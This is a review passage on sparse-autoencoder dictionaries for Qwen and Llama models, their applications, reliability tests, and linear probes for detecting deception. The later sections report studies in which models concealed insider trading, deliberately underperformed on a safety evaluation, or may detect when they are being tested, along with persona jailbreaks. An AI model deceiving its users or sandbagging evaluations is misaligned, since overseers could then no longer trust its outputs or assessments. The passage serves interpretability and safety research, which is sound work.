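Each model has two groups of dictionaries, with one dictionary per layer in each group, for a total of 14 groups and 544 dictionaries. Unlike Llama Scope's, these dictionaries cover only the residual stream, so they don't show directly which part of a layer added a concept or, in the MoE models, which expert did.

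The wide MoE dictionaries are meant to capture finer distinctions. They have four times as many features as the narrow ones and keep twice as many active, so either change could explain a difference between the two.

The Qwen team added a second loss, with a weight of 1/32, to keep features from going unused. In its usual form, this loss trains dead features, which have stopped firing, to reconstruct what the active ones missed. By the end of training, almost all the dictionaries had a negligible number of dead features.

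The team also left out extremely large activations, which occur most often at the first token of a text in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, but didn't publish the cut-off. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size on six of the Qwen3-8B dictionaries. At two of the three layers, all three cut-offs removed the same share of activations, about 0.8%, so the exact value hardly matters there. With those activations removed, the six dictionaries left roughly 21% to 33% of the variance unexplained. With them included, the dictionaries for layer 7 did slightly worse than if they had always produced the average activation. Anyone using these dictionaries should probably ignore their output for the first token.

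### Steering

In the first of two steering examples, a Qwen3 model switched to Chinese partway through answering an English prompt. The researchers ranked the features by how active they were on that answer and found a Chinese-language feature near the top. When they suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English. In the second example, they amplified a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style.

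These are two hand-picked cases. The researchers report no success rate and no comparison with asking the model to stick to English or to write in a classical style.

### Measuring overlap between benchmarks

Developers test models on dozens of benchmarks, and many of the questions are near-repeats. The Qwen team wanted to find the repeats without running many models on every question. It treated the features active on the last token of each question as a rough list of what the question tests.

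If $F$ is the number of different features that a benchmark of $N$ questions activates, and $c_n$ is the average share of them that a random sample of $n$ questions activates, the redundancy score is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

Suppose four questions all activate the same 10 features. The first question covers all 10, so coverage is 1 after each of the four questions, and the score is 4/10, or 0.4. If each question instead activates 10 features of its own, coverage rises from 1/4 to 1/2, 3/4 and 1. These values add up to 2.5, and there are 40 features in total, so the score is 2.5/40, or about 0.06.

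To check the score, the researchers measured how well small samples of each benchmark preserved the full benchmark's ranking of 26 pretraining checkpoints, which differed in amount of training and data mixture. Across 17 benchmarks, this measure of redundancy had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the score.

Benchmark size may explain some of this. Eight copies of the same question would score 0.8 instead of 0.4, and a larger benchmark can also rank models accurately from a smaller share of its questions. The researchers point to exceptions, such as SuperGPQA, which has 26,529 questions and fairly low redundancy. They don't report the obvious baseline, which is how well the number of questions alone predicts the ranking measure.

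The same method can compare pairs of benchmarks. MATH activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates 10% of MATH's. The researchers conclude that a test suite with MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That seems too confident, since MATH doesn't activate the other 37% of GSM8K's features. The two percentages also imply that MATH activates about six times as many features as GSM8K, so it would cover more of GSM8K's features by chance alone. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, the correlation between feature overlap and similarity in the checkpoints' scores was 0.68, or 0.76 after the researchers used MMLU scores to adjust for general ability.

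### A toxicity rule made of features

The toxicity classifier has no trained weights of its own. For each feature, the researchers calculate the share of toxic texts in which it fires on at least one token and subtract the corresponding share for clean texts. They keep the few features with the biggest differences and call a new text toxic if any of them fires.

Here is an invented example with 10 toxic and 10 clean texts:

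| Feature | Toxic texts where it fires | Clean texts where it fires | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Threats | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Addressing someone as "you" | 9 | 7 | 0.2 |

Keeping the top two features gives these results on six new texts:

| Text | Correct label | Features that fire | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You idiot" | Toxic | Insults | Toxic |
| "I'll smash your windows" | Toxic | Threats | Toxic |
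| "People like you never learn" | Toxic | None | Clean |
| "He called me an idiot" | Clean | Insults | Toxic |
| "See you at lunch" | Clean | None | Clean |
| "Your parcel is here" | Clean | None | Clean |

The rule correctly flags two toxic texts, misses one and wrongly flags one harmless text. F1, a score that penalises both kinds of mistake, is 2 × 2 / (2 × 2 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. Adding the third feature would catch the missed text but also wrongly flag the lunch and parcel texts, leaving F1 at 0.67. Extra features can only increase the number of texts flagged, which may be why the researchers gained little from using more than a few.

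They tested the rule on 13 languages, using 4,000 labelled texts per language to choose features and 1,000 to test them. In English, F1 exceeded 0.90 at the best layer of both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Picking the best layer by its test score slightly inflates the result, but the layer with the largest single difference in the texts used to choose features was usually the best or close to it. Choosing features with a tenth of the data kept about 99% of the performance.

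Features chosen on English texts also worked well in Russian and French, but much worse in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. They transferred better in the larger model. Some of the features therefore seem to represent something broader than English swear words, though they are far from universal.

The researchers did not compare the rule with a keyword list or a linear probe trained on the same texts, and such simple baselines sometimes beat dictionaries. An advantage of the rule is that a person can trace each verdict to a feature and a token.

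### Writing safety data for missing features

The team also used a dictionary to find gaps in the data that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They listed features whose descriptions seemed relevant to safety and identified those that the existing data never activated. GPT-4 then wrote prompts from the descriptions, and the researchers kept only prompts that activated the intended feature. The resulting data covered 99.74% of the target features, partly because of this filtering.

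The better test is what happened after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B. All four versions in the table also trained on the same 50,000 general examples.

| Safety examples | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 feature-targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
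| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The targeted data improved accuracy entirely by making the model refuse fewer harmless prompts. Attacks succeeded slightly more often than with either of the other small datasets, so it isn't quite accurate to call the model "safer", though the trade may be a good one.

Alibaba Cloud says in its announcement that the method makes training data about 15 times more efficient, which presumably compares 8,000 examples with 120,000. The figure is shaky because accuracy didn't rise steadily with the amount of real data. Accuracy was 70.25% with 40,000 real examples, lower than with 8,000.

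### Fine-tuning against language mixing

Steering has to run every time the model writes an answer. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, the full paper behind this part of *Qwen-Scope*, instead trained models not to mix languages. They had noticed that the Chinese feature's score tends to rise in the tokens just before a model slips into Chinese. Their training loss adds a penalty for this:

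$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s}\max\left(0,\; f_s(x) - \alpha_s\right)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. In the second, $f_s(x)$ is the score of an unwanted-language feature before ReLU and TopK, and $\alpha_s$ is that feature's average score in the language the model should be writing. If the average is −0.5 and the score reaches 0.7, the penalty is $1.2\lambda$. A score of −0.8 is below the average, so it adds no penalty. The main experiments applied the penalty to two features in each of the last two layers.

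This is the best-controlled application. Deng and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewards staying in one language, and a direct penalty on the probability of tokens in the unwanted language. The table shows the percentage of answers containing the unwanted language for models trained on the larger of two datasets.

| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Token penalty | Feature penalty |
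|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Across five models, three languages and two datasets, the feature penalty had the lowest rate in 28 of 30 comparisons, and reinforcement learning had the lowest in the other two. The advantage varies a lot. For Qwen3-8B and Chinese, the feature penalty and the token penalty differ by about 11 answers out of 27,568. Scores on general benchmarks moved by a few points in both directions.

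### Reinforcement learning against repetition

Sometimes a model repeats the same passage until it reaches its length limit. Reinforcement learning does little to prevent this because it typically compares several answers to the same prompt and favours the better ones. If none of those answers repeats itself this way, the comparison provides no training signal against repetition.

The Qwen team first tried steering models towards better answers, but steering couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning and could make the text less fluent. Bad answers are easier to produce, and clumsy wording matters less in an answer the model is learning to avoid. So in each group of answers, the team generated all but one normally and steered the last towards repetition.

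To find features linked to repetition, the researchers took text in which a model had got stuck repeating itself and compared the first and last occurrences of the same token. Using the same token helps to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the word itself. Turning the features up caused repetition in normal answers, and turning them down reduced it in answers that were prone to it. The features were also active when a model repeated a question because the user had asked it to, so the researchers didn't penalise them directly, although they had done so with the language features.

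On about 10,000 held-out prompts, repetition fell quickly to a very low level in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it modestly. Scores on MGSM, a multilingual maths test, rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points with the steered answers and changed by −0.3 to 1.1 points without them. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed.

The experiment compared the method only with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it shows that adding repetitive answers helps, but not that making them requires a dictionary. A researcher could make them without one by pasting the last sentence of a normal answer 50 times, or by steering with the average difference between activations on repetitive and normal answers.

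### What an outsider can repeat

| Application | Simpler method in the comparison | What an outsider can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | None | Similar examples |
| Benchmark overlap | None | The feature scores, but not the 0.85 correlation |
| Toxicity rule | None | Nearly all of it |
| Safety data | Untargeted synthetic data, more real data | Most of it, after labelling the features |
| Language mixing | Ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, token penalty | Nearly all of it, with public data and code |
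| Repetition | Ordinary reinforcement learning | The method, from a different starting model |

The benchmark study is hard to reproduce, mainly because Qwen hasn't released the 26 checkpoints. Researchers could test the same idea on a panel of public models, but those models differ in many more ways than training time and data mixture. Outsiders also lack the fine-tuned models that the team started from in the repetition experiment.

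A university group could run the language-mixing experiment, because fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the smaller dataset took only about three hours on eight GPUs. Deng and colleagues used their own dictionaries for the Qwen models, so the released dictionaries may give slightly different numbers.

The dictionary files are easy to use. Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base* page lists one of the MoE groups, which can be loaded one layer at a time in SAELens, an open-source library. Each file holds only the encoder and decoder weights and biases, not feature labels. Neuronpedia has a page for browsing features from layer 31 of Qwen3.5-27B, but the page can't run new text through the model.

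The *Qwen-Scope* model card says that dictionaries trained on base models are also reasonable to use on their post-trained versions in most situations, but it gives no error figures. It also forbids using the tools to "interfere with model capabilities" except for scientific research. A developer planning commercial use should read the licence first.

Outsiders also can't retrain the dictionaries on the same text. Alibaba Cloud says the team sampled 500 million tokens from each model's own pretraining data. Using that data should help the dictionaries capture concepts that public English text rarely mentions. *Qwen-Scope* includes no dictionary trained on public text for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

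Some evidence suggests that dictionaries trained on public text are good enough for certain uses. The Llama results on language mixing used Llama Scope, which was trained on public, mostly English text, and the feature penalty still cut slips into Chinese by 76%. *SAEPO* (2026) trained dictionaries for two small Qwen3 base models on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and used them to match related parts of different answers during reinforcement learning.

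In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues, another Alibaba team, also used FineWeb-Edu to train dictionaries for three Qwen3 instruct models. The dictionaries for the two smaller models cover attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. Comparing them with *Qwen-Scope* wouldn't isolate the effect of the training text, because the models and the training method differ too. A cleaner test would be to train a new dictionary for Qwen3-8B-Base on public text with Qwen-Scope's settings, then run the toxicity rule with that dictionary and with Qwen-Scope's.

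## Testing whether a dictionary can be relied on

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still have misleading labels, or features that the model doesn't use. No single test covers all of this, so researchers use several, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

Reconstruction error and L0 are more useful for rejecting a dictionary than for showing that it can be relied on, because quite different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations.

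In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested dictionaries on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They made each activation by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and trained four kinds of dictionary, all with the correct width and L0. Three explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of these, BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens, found 3 of the 3,200. Ordinary TopK, the fourth kind, found 99.9%.

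In real text, some concepts are far more common than others. When Korznikov and colleagues varied the frequencies to reflect this, all four dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance but mostly missed the rare directions. TopK found only 43% of the directions, and the others found 7% to 9%.

The artificial problem is harder than the real one in at least one way. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the overlaps cause interference of about √20/10, or 0.45, compared with 0.11 for 50 features in 4,096 dimensions. But real concepts tend to occur together, which probably makes them harder to separate.

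### Prediction loss with the reconstruction swapped in

The rise in prediction loss reveals errors that are small in size but affect the model's predictions, although averaging over tokens can hide errors that affect only a few of them. Suppose a dictionary has no feature for deception, and the loss rises by 3 on the one token in 10,000 where that matters. The average rises by only 0.0003, which is too small to notice beside the 0.162 for Llama Scope's wide dictionary.

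### Whether a label predicts activations on new text

To test a label, researchers give it to a language model along with new passages and ask it to predict which ones activate the feature. The test catches labels that fit only the few examples used to write them, but it can't show how the feature behaves on kinds of text it leaves out.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. It picked out English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase. Another feature detected Italian topics with an AUC of 0.989 but was mislabeled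 "names of researchers and scientific authors".

A high label score doesn't show that the model has learned anything. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and the labels could still score highly. This is probably because an untrained network's activations still depend on which token it is reading, so a feature can respond consistently to a particular word.

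### Whether changing a feature changes the output

Steering identifies features that accompany a behaviour without causing it. The best-known test of steering is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which covers two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, the researchers took 500 concepts from the labels of Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries. They steered the model towards each concept while it followed ordinary instructions, and another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

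Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small add-on to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
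| Dictionary feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Steering with dictionaries worked much worse than prompting but better than steering with probes, even though probes were among the best at detecting concepts. Evidently, a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor for steering a model to produce it. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the dictionaries' poor performance to the automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas.

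Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed this up on Gemma-2-9B. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and filtered out features with little direct effect on the output. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and layer. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Randomly chosen features with their original labels still steered poorly, much as Wu and colleagues had found.

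Better feature selection therefore closes much of the gap between steering and prompting, but prompting still works better. The result shows that some features steer well, but because only the best matches were kept, it doesn't show that a typical feature does. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

### Comparison with simpler methods

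The detection results in AxBench look bad for dictionaries at first, but much of the problem was the choice of feature. Using labelled examples to choose it raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. That is still slightly below a linear probe and about level with counting words, which needs no access to the model's internals. (Word counts may be flattered here, because a language model wrote the test passages and tends to reuse the same words.)

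Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. They imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods, such as logistic regression, and keeps whichever does best on validation data. When they gave the practitioner the extra option of probes that read dictionary features, the practitioner chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

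Dictionary probes were also tested with few examples, with one category made rare, and with some labels corrupted, because a short list of meaningful features might help more when data are poor. The probes brought no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions.

Dictionary probes initially looked more promising when they read the whole text, beating the baselines on 19.6% of tasks, compared with 2.2% when they read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baselines a good way to read the whole text too, the 19.6% figure dropped to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, describes this as a recurring pattern in the project, in which early gains disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

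Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025. They tested whether dictionaries help detect harmful intent in prompts that differ from the training examples. Linear probes did better, and the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Defenders of dictionaries can fairly reply that probing is the wrong test, because training a probe requires knowing what to look for, whereas a dictionary can reveal something nobody had thought of. Kantamneni and colleagues found two examples. A punctuation feature led them to notice that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Another feature made them suspect that some labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, were wrong, and a panel of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels.

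Logistic regression could reproduce both findings, so dictionaries weren't strictly necessary. But the findings first came from a dictionary, which is some evidence that dictionaries are useful for discovery. Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence, since their dictionary found planted oddities more reliably than a language model reading the same documents.

### Comparison with partly random dictionaries

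Korznikov and colleagues also measured how much of a dictionary's score depends on learning the right directions. They trained ordinary dictionaries and versions with one part fixed at random values, while the rest learned as usual. These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
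|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test copies feature strengths from one word to another. A good edit to "Paris" changes the model's answer for the city's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The dictionary with the nearly random decoder matched the trained one on this test, and its labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained dictionary's labels.

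However, the "nearly random" dictionaries could still learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length one) of at least 0.8 with its starting point. It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

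The versions with a fully random part are a cleaner comparison, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines match trained dictionaries, but their statistics are more mixed. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained dictionaries did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

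The causal results for Llama are hard to interpret. Every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, but an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving everything else unchanged.

Label scores and single-feature probing look like the weakest evidence that a dictionary is reliable, because partly random dictionaries score almost as well on both as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training partly random versions alongside any new dictionary and reporting the difference in scores on each measure.

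### Agreement across random seeds

Training a dictionary starts from random weights, so a second run with a different seed may produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired up the features of two such runs. They counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The shared portion was 30% for dictionaries with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% for smaller dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M.

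Many of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the other run had no similar feature. A dictionary is therefore not a complete list of a model's concepts, and a feature may be missing only because of the random seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 to find out which features reappear across runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov's dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. The features that almost never reappeared mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Their labels also described word fragments more often.

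These unstable features still carry some information. Those from one run seem to cover much the same region of activation space as those from another but divide it up differently, as two people might describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. A single feature's direction in such a region is partly arbitrary, so a researcher would do better to study the group.

Newer training methods have not solved the problem. This table shows how often features reappeared in GPT-2 under four methods at similar sparsity. "Stable" features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

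| Method | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older penalty on feature strengths | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU, with learned thresholds | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several L0 values at once | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |

TopK reconstructs best but is the least stable, and training on far more data still left about 8% of its features unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off between reconstruction and stability by pooling features from several runs, keeping those most likely to reappear, and briefly training the result. In probing tests, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight methods released over about 14 months and found that newer ones were only slightly better, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

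Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger models and wider dictionaries, so a 70-billion-parameter model could well have more unstable features than GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Outsiders can't measure this from a release with one dictionary per layer. Releases with several may not help either. For example, Google's team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

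### Why the training text matters

Researchers without the model's training data have to train the dictionary on other text, and their choice of text affects which concepts get features. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, the dictionaries mostly found the common directions. Which directions are common depends on the dictionary's training text, which may be very different from the model's.

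Features for three different things could all be labeled "deception". A dictionary trained on web pages may learn a feature for people lying to one another, because web pages include many novels, crime reports and articles about fraud. A dictionary trained on chat logs may learn a feature for requests to write scam emails or play a con artist. The third is an assistant knowingly misleading its user, which is rare in both kinds of data and might get no feature at all.

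The main releases don't show how much a dictionary's training text matters in practice. Llama Scope's web-trained dictionaries worked fairly well on chats on average, and Goodfire's chat-trained dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B has features for subjects like physics. But Goodfire published no web-trained dictionary for the same layer to compare it with. A direct test would be to train one dictionary on each kind of text, with the same seed and settings, and check whether both can represent a known direction, such as the one for refusal, with a few features.

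The model can also generate the dictionary's training text. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 project, FaithfulSAE, which found that this made dictionaries more consistent across seeds. The method suits releases that include only weights because it requires no outside data, but the model may seldom generate text about the rare behaviour a researcher wants to study.

### A worked case: a feature labelled "deception"

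Suppose a researcher has Goodfire's dictionary for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. A feature labelled "deception" becomes active while Llama tells a customer that a ticket can't be refunded. Is Llama deceiving the customer? That would mean giving a false answer while representing the true one, and the label alone is nowhere near enough to show it. McGrath and colleagues say they hadn't verified that the dictionary's finely distinguished behaviour features have distinct effects. The researcher would need to show the following:

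1. The answer is false. If the ticket really is non-refundable, there is nothing to explain.
2. Llama has the right information. It should give the correct refund terms when someone asks neutrally, otherwise this may be an honest mistake.
3. The feature distinguishes lying from related things. It should be active when Llama knowingly misleads someone, and mostly inactive on crime fiction, honest errors, role-play and polite refusals.
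4. It works on new topics, languages and chat formats, unlike the "living room" feature.
5. It adds something to simpler methods. A linear probe trained on the same examples, or a language model reading the conversation, may detect the lies just as well.
6. It reappears with another seed and other training text. If it doesn't, the researcher should test the group of related features instead.
7. Turning it down makes Llama give the correct terms, and turning down random features of similar strength doesn't. The researcher has to check the facts, because strong steering can make answers false by itself.

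Even a good detector can be wrong about a single case. Suppose the feature is active on 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 8% of the flagged answers are deceptive, so for the refund case the first two checks matter more than the feature.

If the feature had stayed inactive, that would be weak evidence of honesty, because a single dictionary for one layer could easily lack the relevant feature.

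## Reading internal states without a dictionary

A researcher who wants to know whether Llama is lying about a refund can train a probe on examples of lies, even if no dictionary contains the right feature. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, need no examples of lying and give their readings in words.

### A probe for deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trains a probe on Llama 3.3 70B with pairs of examples that differ only in the instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes the setup. One instruction begins "Pretend you are an honest person", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The researchers supply the same reply in both cases, such as a statement about blue whales, instead of letting the model write one. The probe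 reads the residual stream on the reply and learns to identify which instruction came before it. It skips the last five tokens, so it can't just rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

The probe's AUC was above 0.96 on tests quite different from the training pairs, including scenarios in which Llama concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used much the same method on two Qwen models and set the threshold so that a probe would wrongly flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary examples. At that rate, most of the flagged examples can still be false alarms when lies are rare.

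The probe also fired on some honest replies, and a follow-up study found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. This makes some sense, since a model about to deceive someone and a model about to write a story are both going to make something up.

### How well deception probes transfer

Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with 57 different pairs of instructions and tested them on ten datasets. The table compares the original instructions with the best of 23 pairs written for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

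| Test | Original instructions (AUC) | Best targeted pair (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Lying in a game, as instructed | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

An AUC of 0.374 is worse than guessing, so on that test the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The right-hand column shows an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best pair for each test after seeing the results. When they used separate examples to choose one probe for all the tests, the average was 0.721.

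The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, both on Gemma and in a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B. The choice of layer explained 3% on Gemma and 6% on Llama, although the researchers tried only three layers on Gemma. Probes trained directly on examples from a test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten tests. The activations therefore contain the information needed to detect lies, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often misses another kind.

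Larger models have the same problem. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, instead of linear probes, to detect lies by Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and two models of 24 and 27 billion parameters. With all the available data and layers, the networks averaged an AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. For Llama, the AUC fell to 0.49 on questions where the model changed its answer under pressure to avoid harm. Training on more examples generally made transfer to new kinds slightly worse.

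The probes were trained on data in which a system prompt told the models to lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly detect this instruction, and on Llama the drop was smallest for a game whose system prompts can also tell the model to lie. The instructed pairs used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues have the same weakness. A model that decides on its own to mislead someone may have quite different internal states.

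Casademunt and colleagues found a more natural test in Qwen3, which often makes false statements about subjects like the Tiananmen protests without being told to lie. It sometimes answers correctly, which shows that it has the information. The researchers trained linear probes on 306 unrelated instructed pairs, then applied them to Qwen's answers on censored topics. They also showed Qwen its own answers, as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. The probes did nearly as well as this question on an 8-billion-parameter model but worse on the 32-billion-parameter one. Their main advantage was that they took less compute, since Qwen often writes a long response when asked to judge an answer.

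A model may not have a single deception direction. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (*Caught in the Act*, 2025) repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and looked for another. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. Their probes were no better than chance on 1.5-billion-parameter models but more than 90% accurate on reasoning versions of larger ones. Different training pairs could easily lead to different directions, which would help explain why probes transfer so unevenly.

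*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes probes meant to detect whether Llama 3.3 70B is being tested. The validation data contrasted benchmark questions with messages from real users. These also differ in style, so a probe could use style to tell them apart without detecting any awareness of a test.

### The Assistant Axis

A direction found in one model may be a quirk of that model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the same structure in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, from engineers to ghosts, and asked each character 240 questions under five versions of the instructions. That gave 1,200 answers per character. A language model filtered out the answers that didn't play the part, and the researchers averaged the activations of the rest. The axis is the difference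 between two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{characters}}$$

The first average comes from the model answering as its usual self and the second from all the characters it fully played.

Lu and colleagues found the line along which the characters varied most in each model and compared where the characters fell on it, because directions from different models can't be compared number by number. The characters' positions correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. Bards and ghosts were near one end, and reviewers and consultants were near the other, close to the models' default voice. This line also pointed in much the same direction as the axis.

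Agreement among all three models was mostly limited to the main line of variation. On the second-biggest line, Qwen and Llama had a correlation of 0.89, but their correlations with Gemma were both below 0.61. On the third, Gemma had almost nothing in common with the other two. This drop makes the agreement on the main line more convincing. All three models were given the same characters and questions, and if these shared materials alone had produced the match, it would probably have continued on the second and third lines. Still, Claude helped write the list of characters, and a different list might give a different main line.

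Steering Qwen away from the Assistant end made it more likely to claim it had lived a human life. When playing an economist, it said it was born in São Paulo. In long simulated conversations, all three models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. Drift correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers on the next turn. It is a crude warning sign, because the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but demons give more harmful answers.

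Lu and colleagues used the axis to limit drift with a rule they call activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Suppose $v$ has length one and the minimum $\tau$ is 5. An activation with a projection of 3 gets $2v$ added, which raises the projection to 5, while one with a projection of 8 stays the same. Capping 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller.

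Researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with axes taken from the matching instruct models. When given "My job is to" to complete, the steered base models described helpful professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and spiritual roles less often. Assistant training therefore seems to have built on characters already present in the base models.

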